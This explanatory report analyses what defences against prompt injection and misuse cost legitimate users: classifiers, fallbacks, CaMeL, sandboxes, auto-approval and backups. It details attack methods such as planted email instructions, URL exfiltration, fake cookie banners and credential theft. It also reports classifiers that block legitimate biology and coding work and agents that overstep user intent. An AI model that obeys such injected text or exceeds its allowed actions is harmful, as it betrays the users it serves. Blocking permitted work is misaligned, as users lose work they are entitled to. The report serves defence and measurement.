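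The share of blocked emails that are attacks also depends on how common attacks are. If the bookkeeper receives 2,000 emails a month and 20 contain hidden instructions, the original filter would catch 19 of them and wrongly block about ten others. About two in three blocked emails would then be attacks, although the filter is no more accurate than before. A buyer who knows only a vendor's false positive rate can't tell what share of blocked emails will be attacks.

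A filter can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the first example, it wrongly blocks about 53 requests for each attack it stops. If each wrong block costs someone $2 in lost time, the filter pays for itself if the average attack would have done more than about $105 of damage. Thousands of wrong blocks may be justified when the filter stops one person from making a biological weapon.

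Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a filter checks each of an agent's 100 steps and has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each one, it will interrupt 39% of harmless tasks. At 0.05%, it will interrupt 5%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on certain subjects, so fewer tasks would be interrupted, but people who work on those subjects would face most of the interruptions.

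### What classifiers and detectors cost

In early 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that check what the user sends and what the model writes. The filters are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

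The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the compute used. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of forbidden help. It adds so little compute mostly because it works in two stages. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange, and a classifier that needs more decides only on the exchanges the probe flags. According to SC Media, the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 work the same way.

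Two stages can also reduce false positives, since both must flag a request before the system blocks it. If the probe flags 2% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly confirms 2.5% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. But an attack now gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe catches 98% of attacks and the classifier confirms 97% of those, the system catches about 95%.

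Benchmarks for needless refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, from 2023, has 250, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Current models do well on such tests. Opus 5 helped with 99.8% of the sensitive but legitimate coding requests mentioned earlier, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. However, Anthropic ran that test on Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The test measures how often the model itself refuses, and an ordinary Fable user's requests must also get past the classifiers.

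An agent can lose more work than a chatbot because one wrong block may ruin a whole task. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, set agents harmless office, travel and banking tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 69% of them without any defence. With a detector that deleted any tool output it judged malicious, the agent completed only 41%, mostly because the detector deleted harmless data the agent needed. A different defence, which repeated the user's request after each tool call, raised completion to about 85% and also made attacks less successful. The model and detector are now old, but the results show that a defence can hinder or help legitimate work, so developers have to measure its effect.

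### Whom Claude Fable blocks

Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can get Mythos. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker Opus model usually answers instead. This is better for the user than a refusal, but someone who chose Fable for a hard problem may find the weaker answer useless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of many probably harmless requests that the company deliberately has its classifiers block. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers usually reaches harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

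Biologists were the most affected. When Fable 5 launched in June, its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Legitimate biology is hard to separate from dangerous biology because makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

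Anthropic put the share of sessions that the safeguards interrupt at under 5% on average, but the rate could vary widely by subject. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the safeguards interrupt all of those but only 1% of the rest, the average is still just under 5%.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%. This helped students, clinicians, and people with questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

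Programmers saw the opposite change. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploits one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models until July. When the company tested other models, all of them could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The classifier may have helped get the controls lifted, but it can't have prevented much harm if attackers could get the same code from weaker models.

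Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity rules in September with Fable 5.1. Users can now look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for exploits or penetration testing (trying to break into a client's system with permission) still go to an Opus model. Anthropic warns that the classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than Opus 5's.

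Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the reduction comes from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show that the classifier has become 60% more accurate. Anthropic also counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to block that kind of request. So when a drug developer's molecular design work goes to Opus, the count leaves it out, even though the work is legitimate.

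### The same model with and without safeguards

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the difference between their scores on harmless tasks measures the work lost to safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes this 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity.

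Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The new model beat it by 8.6 points without safeguards and by 3.5 points with them, so the safeguards removed more than half of the new model's advantage. Some of the gap could be chance, since Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on a related science benchmark.

The lost points also understate how often the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks, because Opus 4.8 took over those tasks and may have solved some of them. If it solved 40% of them and Mythos would have solved 61%, a loss of 5.1 points would mean that the safeguards interrupted about a quarter of all tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic scored interrupted tasks as zero, so Opus 4.8 could not recover any of the lost points.

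A fallback can also weaken security. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened while the fallback model was running. If an agent is reading a stranger's email when a cybersecurity classifier misfires, the model that takes over may be easier to manipulate. Developers who use fallbacks should therefore test the weaker model for prompt injection too, with the same permissions.

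### Who gets Mythos

Vetting users lets Anthropic apply different filters to groups with different rates of attack. A request for exploit code is more likely to be legitimate if it comes from a hospital's security team that has proved its identity than if it comes from an anonymous account, so Anthropic can block fewer of the team's requests at the same level of risk.

When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the US government and which relaxes only the biology safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, and the company planned to add Mythos. Other business customers could benefit from Mythos indirectly through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests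 fixes.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November but expanded both programs. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply. A vetted laboratory may lose little work to the classifiers, but a student or independent security researcher with the same question has no organisation to apply through and still gets the weaker model.

### Refusing only when an injection would work

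Prompt injection detectors cause a different kind of needless refusal. Most stop the task whenever they find a planted instruction, even if the model would have ignored it. Anyone who can email the bookkeeper could then make the assistant refuse to summarise the inbox. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes refusing only when the model is likely to obey the instruction.

Their method uses attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a text. A model has hundreds of components called attention heads, each with its own weights. For each head, BASIS calculates

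ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

where the instructions come from the developer and the data is the untrusted text, such as an email. A value near 1 means that the head gives nearly all of this weight to the instructions.

Two simple statistical models, called probes, use these ratios. An existence probe estimates the probability that the data contains a planted instruction, and a breach probe estimates the probability that the model will follow it. BASIS refuses only if both estimates exceed their thresholds. The model calculates its attention weights while reading the input, so BASIS can decide whether to refuse before the model writes anything, without running a second model.

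To train the breach probe, the researchers ran each attack on the model and recorded whether it worked. The probes relied on mostly different attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about ten heads were enough to detect an injection, while predicting whether the model would obey it took between 100 and 300.

Qin and colleagues measure needless refusal as the share of injected inputs a defence refuses, out of those the model resists without it. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged whether texts were positive or negative. With the plainest instructions and no defence, the model resisted 322 of 500 attacks. Ordinary detectors refused 89% to 100% of those 322 inputs, and BASIS refused 12.4%.

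BASIS let eight attacks succeed in that test, while the strictest detectors let none through. It also completed 282 more tasks than a detector that refuses everything suspicious, or about 35 more for each successful attack. That trade-off is good for an assistant that sorts product reviews but probably bad for an agent that pays invoices.

When the developer repeated the task after the data and added an explicit safety warning, all 500 attacks failed. Every refusal by an ordinary detector was therefore unnecessary, while BASIS refused nothing. Developers should try such instructions before adding a detector, since they take very little effort to add.

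Across six open models and four tasks, BASIS needlessly refused 18.4% of the inputs the models would have resisted, and it caught 93.2% of the attacks that would have worked. It refused no clean inputs. Translation was the hardest task, with 30.7% needless refusals. A single probe trained on all the data did almost as well, with 18.7% needless refusals and 92.9% of attacks caught, so the benefit comes mainly from predicting whether a model will obey, and very little comes from having two probes.

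The breach probe is also BASIS's weak point. The researchers gave an attacker access to the probe's scores and used an automated search to find text that both controlled Qwen3-8B and lowered the estimated chance of a breach. Of 50 such attacks, 45 worked without a defence and 12, or 24%, still worked with BASIS. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 37%. An ordinary detector would probably have stopped most of these attacks, because it would have refused as soon as it found the injection.

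Few real attackers can see a probe's scores, and the other three adaptive attacks tested all failed against BASIS. But BASIS needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide, so few buyers can use it. The tests also covered text tasks such as summaries and gave the model no tools to misuse. BASIS seems best suited to someone running an open model on work where an occasional successful injection does little damage.

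### Measuring the work people lose

A firm can find out what a new filter would block by letting it record its decisions for a month without enforcing them. Staff then review a random sample of the flagged requests. In the example with a million requests, a sample of 200 would include about four attacks, so reviewers would soon have a good estimate of the false alarms. They couldn't find missed attacks this way, because there would be only five among some 995,000 allowed requests. To measure how many attacks the filter misses, the firm has to plant some of its own.

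The results are more useful when the firm separates them by type of user. The table uses invented figures to divide the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests among three groups.

| Users | Legitimate requests | Wrongly blocked | Share blocked | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 960,000 | 960 | 0.1% | 48 |
| Programmers | 30,000 | 1,050 | 3.5% | 210 |
| Life scientists | 10,000 | 2,990 | 29.9% | 1,794 |

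The overall block rate is 0.5%, but life scientists lose nearly a third of their requests. They send 1% of the requests but account for 87% of the abandoned tasks. A developer who saw only the average might try to improve the filter slightly for everyone, when a separate rule for life scientists would save far more work.

Abandoned work is a better measure than refusals because, after a refusal, one user may reword the question and get an answer in ten seconds, while another may give up on a week's project. The firm can tell these cases apart by following each session after a block and recording whether the user finished the task, how long it took and whether the result was good enough. Counting refusals alone would make a user who tried five times look worse off than one who left after the first attempt.

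Severity should be estimated separately, in hours or money. If a filter sends a question about cholesterol to a weaker model, the user may lose nothing, because that model can answer it well. An agent that stops halfway through renaming 4,000 files may leave its owner worse off than if it had never started. The estimate should also include time spent on approval prompts and losses from errors that persist because a model rejected a true correction. All of these losses should be attributed to the defence, even when it works as intended.

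Logs don't show people who have stopped asking. A biologist whom Fable blocked every day in June may have given up and never learned that the rules changed in August, and the resulting fall in blocked requests would look like an improvement. Surveys of former users and comparisons with a similar group whose access didn't change can reveal some of this loss.

Users can help count the legitimate work that was blocked only if they know a safeguard intervened. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI models. Hiding a safeguard helps security, because attackers can probe a visible one to find its limits, and a developer may have to make a visible one broader to compensate. But a researcher who gets a deliberately worse answer could easily blame the model or the question, and would have no reason to report a false positive. After an outcry, which the programmer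 Simon Willison covered on his blog, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible.

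## Limiting and undoing what a manipulated agent does

A shop that lets its customer service staff give refunds expects some customers to lie, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived, or to threaten the employee. The shop gives its staff rules, and its software caps how much they can refund to each customer, so an employee who believes a lie can lose only a limited sum. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends that developers take the same approach with AI agents, by asking what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position and building those.

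OpenAI makes this comparison because the most effective attacks on agents increasingly resemble the tricks people play on each other. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that followed up on a company restructuring and listed some routine-looking tasks, including submitting an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The email said the assistant was fully authorized to do this kind of work. The attack succeeded half the time in testing. A filter that classifies incoming text would probably miss such an email, because it would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary facts.

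A cap on the refunds an agent can issue limits losses whether or not anyone notices that a request is fraudulent. Ordinary software enforces the cap, so a persuasive email can't change it. Such limits can also block legitimate work, and designs differ in this as much as in the attacks they contain.

### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI decides where limits belong using source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attack needs a source, which is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For the bookkeeper's email assistant, the sources include incoming mail, attachments and any web page it opens. The sinks include sending mail, moving money and writing to its own notes. For each pair, a developer can remove the source or the sink, or put a check between them. If the assistant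 can read strangers' mail but can't send anything, it may still write a misleading summary, but it can't email out the firm's invoices.

Loading a web address is a sink that is easy to overlook. It sends the address to the site's owner, and the address can contain a secret. For example, a planted instruction might make the assistant load an image from the attacker's site, using an address that ends in a client's bank balance. The attacker then reads the balance in the site's logs, and the user may notice nothing.

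According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company's Safe Url check guards against this by checking whether the exact address is already public. A separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, builds an index of addresses it finds on the open web. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it. An address that ends in a client's balance is very unlikely to be there. When an address is missing, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. Safe Url doesn't rely on a list of trusted websites because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could route the request through one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

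Safe Url doesn't depend on detecting the attack, but it can't stop every leak. In principle, an attacker could publish ten harmless pages, one for each digit, wait for the crawler to find them, and have the assistant load them in the order of the digits in the balance. OpenAI also warns that a public page can still contain false claims or planted instructions.

### CaMeL on one email task

Safe Url guards one sink. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which puts checks on all of an agent's tools. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the March statement to the address given in the last email from Harlow Paper, a supplier. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through a similar task.

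A planning model sees only the bookkeeper's request, and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
mail = latest_email("Harlow Paper")
address = ask_reader("Where should statements go?", mail)
send_email(to=address, attach="March statement")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the email, which is never passed to the planning model. In the second line, a separate reading model extracts the address. This model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its output. The interpreter also records that the address came from an outsider's email. Before running the third line, it applies a rule for sending mail, which allows known recipients and requires the bookkeeper's approval for anyone else.

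Now suppose the email contains an instruction to forward all of last year's invoices. The reading model may follow it, but it can only return an address, and the program has no line that forwards invoices. The email could instead instruct the reading model to return the attacker's address. That attack would defeat a design Willison proposed in 2023, which also separated planning from reading but didn't track where values came from. CaMeL's interpreter does track this, so it detects that the unfamiliar recipient came from an outsider's email and requires the bookkeeper's approval.

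CaMeL is a form of tolerance because it limits what happens after the reading model is manipulated, rather than making that model harder to manipulate. Benchmark results often don't show this, because an attack counts as successful only if the attacker achieves their goal. CaMeL therefore gets a low attack success rate even when the reading model is manipulated.

### The tasks CaMeL loses and the lies it lets through

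Several teams reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's security rules switched on, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 40.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 87.0% with no defence. Both papers present competing systems, so their teams had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

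*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's creators, gives a more favourable estimate. The team tested five models on professional tasks that several agents share, with the security rules switched off. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to write better plans, so the loss will probably keep shrinking.

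CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the planning model has to write code for data it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output format in advance, since the planner couldn't look at a result and adjust. Some requests can't work at all, such as the bookkeeper saying "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the steps are in untrusted text that the planner can't read.

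Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on the model. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it, so for GPT-5.5 the test shows only the loss. CaMeL's remaining benefit for such a model is a guarantee that also covers untried attacks, because text the planner never reads can't add a step to the plan.

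That guarantee doesn't cover whether the data the plan handles is true. The reading model may still return a fraudster's account number, and the program will run exactly as planned. A rule could require approval before any payment to an account number that came from an email, but someone has to write such rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is very nervous about designs that require ordinary users to think about security policies. And if the bookkeeper only wants to see the number, there is no action for a rule to check.

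False content can also steer an agent between steps that the plan allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

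An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the fake one and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers considered comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, but they also designed an attack on the weak point of each check.

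Other systems from 2026 complete more tasks but offer a weaker guarantee. SecureClaw lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and it completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. Kairos completed 84.6% of tasks in its own test, while 1.3% of attacks succeeded. For work in which a single successful attack does little damage, this tradeoff is probably better than CaMeL's. Peters-Gill and colleagues instead extended CaMeL's guarantee to teams of agents, where one agent might otherwise pass a stranger's text to another as an instruction. Their extension lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

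### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

CaMeL keeps everything an outsider wrote away from the planner. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets some of it through in forms too narrow to hold an instruction. The model that reads the outside text can pass only certain data types to the model that has the privileges. It may pass numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance, but no free text.

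The researchers built three agents with and without this defence.

| Agent's job | What the planner receives | Tasks completed without and with the defence | Attacks that succeeded without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping online | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
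| Fixing software bugs | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

Scheduling loses nothing when the reading model reduces a message to narrow fields, because a meeting time is already a choice from a list. A bug report explains what goes wrong, and much of that explanation is lost when the model reduces it to categories and line numbers. The bookkeeper's work includes both kinds of task, since an invoice number or a due date fits into a narrow field but a client's account of why a bill is wrong doesn't.

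A value in the right form can still be false, as when a seller raises a product's scores by flooding its page with fake praise. The shopping agent uses the median score, which can't move far if only a few reviews are fake but could if most are. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem and don't claim to prevent it. Developers also have to decide which fields each job needs, and the bug-fixing agent took a lot of testing to get right.

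A simpler safeguard, which needs no second model, is to limit the model's privileges. The NCSC advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to every tool the model can use. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* summarises the resulting advice as giving a model no more privileges than the parties it interacts with. When the assistant opens a stranger's email, its privileges should therefore drop to the stranger's. A stranger can write to the bookkeeper but can't search the mailbox or send mail in the firm's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it is working with that email.

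The assistant's powers have to stay reduced for as long as the text can influence the model, which in practice means until it starts a new session without the email. The same restriction would have to apply whenever the assistant reads notes it took from the email, because they could contain the stranger's instruction. The rule also prevents jobs that need both the stranger's text and the firm's data, such as answering a new customer's question from old invoices. A developer can make some of these jobs possible by splitting them between two sessions. One session reads the email and passes on an invoice number and a choice from a list of common questions, and the other looks up the answer.

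### Approval prompts

Many of these limits work by checking with the user. CaMeL asks about an unfamiliar recipient, and Safe Url may warn about an unfamiliar link. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), ChatGPT's agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, and on sensitive sites such as a bank's, a "Watch Mode" pauses the agent whenever the user leaves the tab.

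Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at first asked for approval before every file change, command and network request. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. Someone who approved 93% of requests without reading any would stop only 7% of the dangerous ones, on average. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. To measure careless approval, a firm would have to plant dangerous requests and count how many users approved.

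Anthropic found that experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This kind of supervision can catch an agent that goes visibly off course, but is less likely to catch a single outgoing message among hundreds of ordinary steps.

Even a user who reads every confirmation prompt may be unable to judge it, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A prompt to approve sending the March statement to accounts@harlow-paper.example looks harmless unless the bookkeeper also knows that the address first appeared in an email this morning and that the firm has never written to it. CaMeL's interpreter already records where the address came from, so a developer could add that to the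 prompt.

Attention also fails for reasons no developer controls. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in the project's folder, but blocks the network by default. The agent can mostly work within these limits without asking, and Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts would be more likely to concern something risky, such as a new network connection, so they would deserve more of the user's attention.

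Anthropic designed a stricter version for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because most Cowork users can't judge whether a programmer's commands are safe. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folder the user has chosen, and passwords stay outside it. The user can let the agent only read files, change them without deleting any, or both change and delete them. An instruction in a malicious file could still lead the agent to damage the chosen folder, but the code it runs can't reach the rest of the computer.

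A sandbox limits harm even when the model doesn't detect an attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained routine setup steps, along with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction appeared to come from the user, so the model's defences did not flag it. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions outside the model, such as blocking the connection or access to the credentials, would have prevented this.

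But an attacker may be able to send data out through a connection the sandbox has to allow, such as Cowork's connection to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its list of permitted sites. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own key.

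In source-sink terms, Anthropic had put a website on the list without treating everything a program could do there as a sink. The bookkeeper's firm could make the same mistake by letting its assistant use a file-sharing service, where anyone can have an account.

In all these cases, the standard components Anthropic used, such as the virtual machine software, held up, and the parts it had written itself failed. A firm that builds its own agent should therefore use established sandboxing tools where it can. Isolation also makes the agent harder for security staff to monitor, because the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers can't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators have to fetch its logs afterwards.

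### Automatic approval

Even in a sandbox, some actions need a decision about whether to allow them. In auto mode, Anthropic's action classifier makes that decision instead of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. A planted instruction can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier. The classifier also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a misled agent can't persuade it to allow a dangerous action. The classifier's fast first stage tends towards blocking, and its slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags.

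Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

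The artificial attempts most resemble prompt injection, and about one in 18 got past both stages. Nobody tailored them to evade the classifier, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. In the 52 real cases, the agents overstepped on their own initiative. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

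Anthropic considers auto mode clearly better for people who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm is less disruptive than if it ended the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. This also limits how many times a manipulated agent can try variations of the same dangerous step.

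### Restoring what the agent changed

Someone has to notice and repair any harm that these limits don't stop. Logs are of limited help. Anthropic warns that after a planted instruction has led an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The firm may first hear of the attack from an outsider, such as a supplier who never received a payment.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well standard operating system tools can prevent, detect and reverse changes to the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings. The agent ran on a user's Linux computer and could change these files as part of its normal work. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already manipulated it.

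The three tools that blocked all six ways the researchers tried to change the agent's memory file also blocked an update the operator had approved, because the operating system received the same request from the same agent in both cases.

Detection had a similar problem. One tool, which compares files before and after a run, flagged 52 of 55 attacks but also 32 of 60 ordinary runs. A more selective method flagged only 3 of the 60 ordinary runs, but it could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. The system's records showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it, but they did so equally well for attacks and for matching harmless work. An investigator can therefore use them to decide what to inspect, but not to determine whether an attack took place.

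To test recovery, the researchers made a backup, let the agent make one legitimate change, corrupted its files and then restored them. They kept some backups where the agent could write and protected others by keeping them where it couldn't. Both kinds restored the files after ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach, only the protected ones survived. In another test with eight kinds of attack, protected backups restored the files exactly every time.

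Every successful restoration also removed the legitimate change. The researchers designed the test so that this would happen, so the result doesn't show how much a real user would lose. In their runs of ordinary work, half the sessions changed no more than one of the agent's own files, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files per session depending on the type of work. An agent that constantly updates its memory loses more in a restoration than one that rarely does.

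The loss also depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. If a fraudster's account number has been in the assistant's notes for three weeks, yesterday's backup contains it too. A backup from before the attack is clean, but if the assistant makes ten useful notes a day, restoring it would delete about 200 notes. The firm could instead restore the old version alongside the current one and review the differences. Deleting only the notes that came from the fraudster's email may not be enough, because the assistant may have used the false number in others, such as a payment schedule. The records also need to show which notes the assistant based on earlier ones.

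The agent's memory needs cleaning before it runs again, and Anthropic expects that checks on saved memory at the start of a session will need to become more common. The original email also needs to be removed from the inbox, or the restored assistant may read it and make the same mistake.

A backup of the agent's own files can't reverse what it has done elsewhere. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of agent systems and found that restoring an earlier version of the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. None of these failures involved an attacker, so the proportions may differ for manipulated agents. Wang and colleagues also note that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including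 payments. A firm therefore needs a record of completed payments outside the agent, and the agent should have to check it before paying anyone.

### What the limits cost users

Limits on an agent burden users with unfinished tasks, interruptions, delays and reversed work. Designers can often trade one of these burdens for another. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a shell (the program through which an agent runs commands) that tracks where data came from. The shell asks for approval before a command moves data unsafely, such as by sending private data over the network. The agent completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks when someone was available to approve requests, and 58.8% when the researchers denied every request. On Terminal-Bench, the test of programming agents, the drop was smaller, from 67.8% to 61.8%.

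A firm that wants an agent to work overnight should therefore compare the lower figures. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than a given number of human interventions. A buyer could ask for this share at limits of zero, one and five interventions per task.

Better tracking can also reduce the number of approval requests. On Terminal-Bench with no approvals available, a simpler form of data tracking led to 33.4 denied requests per task, compared with 2.1 for Flowsh. During attacks, Flowsh made 1.2 requests on average before a denial stopped the attack, while a standard sandbox made 3.5. The attack figures assume that the user correctly refuses the dangerous request, which is less likely if they have already seen many unnecessary ones.

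Delay has received less attention than lost tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because CaMeL has to write a program, run it under restrictions, rewrite it after errors and call a second model to read untrusted text. A few extra seconds may not matter when an agent is preparing a monthly statement, but they would matter to a customer waiting in a chat.

| Limit | Tasks lost | Interruptions | Delay | Undone work |
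|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | From 13 points with strong models to 47 points in a less favourable test | Questions about values from outside | Programs to write and rerun, and a second model | None |
| Numbers and choices only | None for shopping and scheduling, 23 points for bug fixing | None | A second model, and fields to design for each job | None |
| Lower privileges after reading outside text | Jobs that mix outside text with private data, unless someone splits them | None | New sessions | None |
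| Sandbox | Work that needs a blocked file or connection | 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code | Little, or the start of a virtual machine | None |
| Automatic approval | Few, since the agent can usually try another way | A question after repeated blocks | A check before each risky action | None |
| Restoring a backup | None | Someone has to choose which backup to restore | The agent stops during the repair | Legitimate changes made since the backup |

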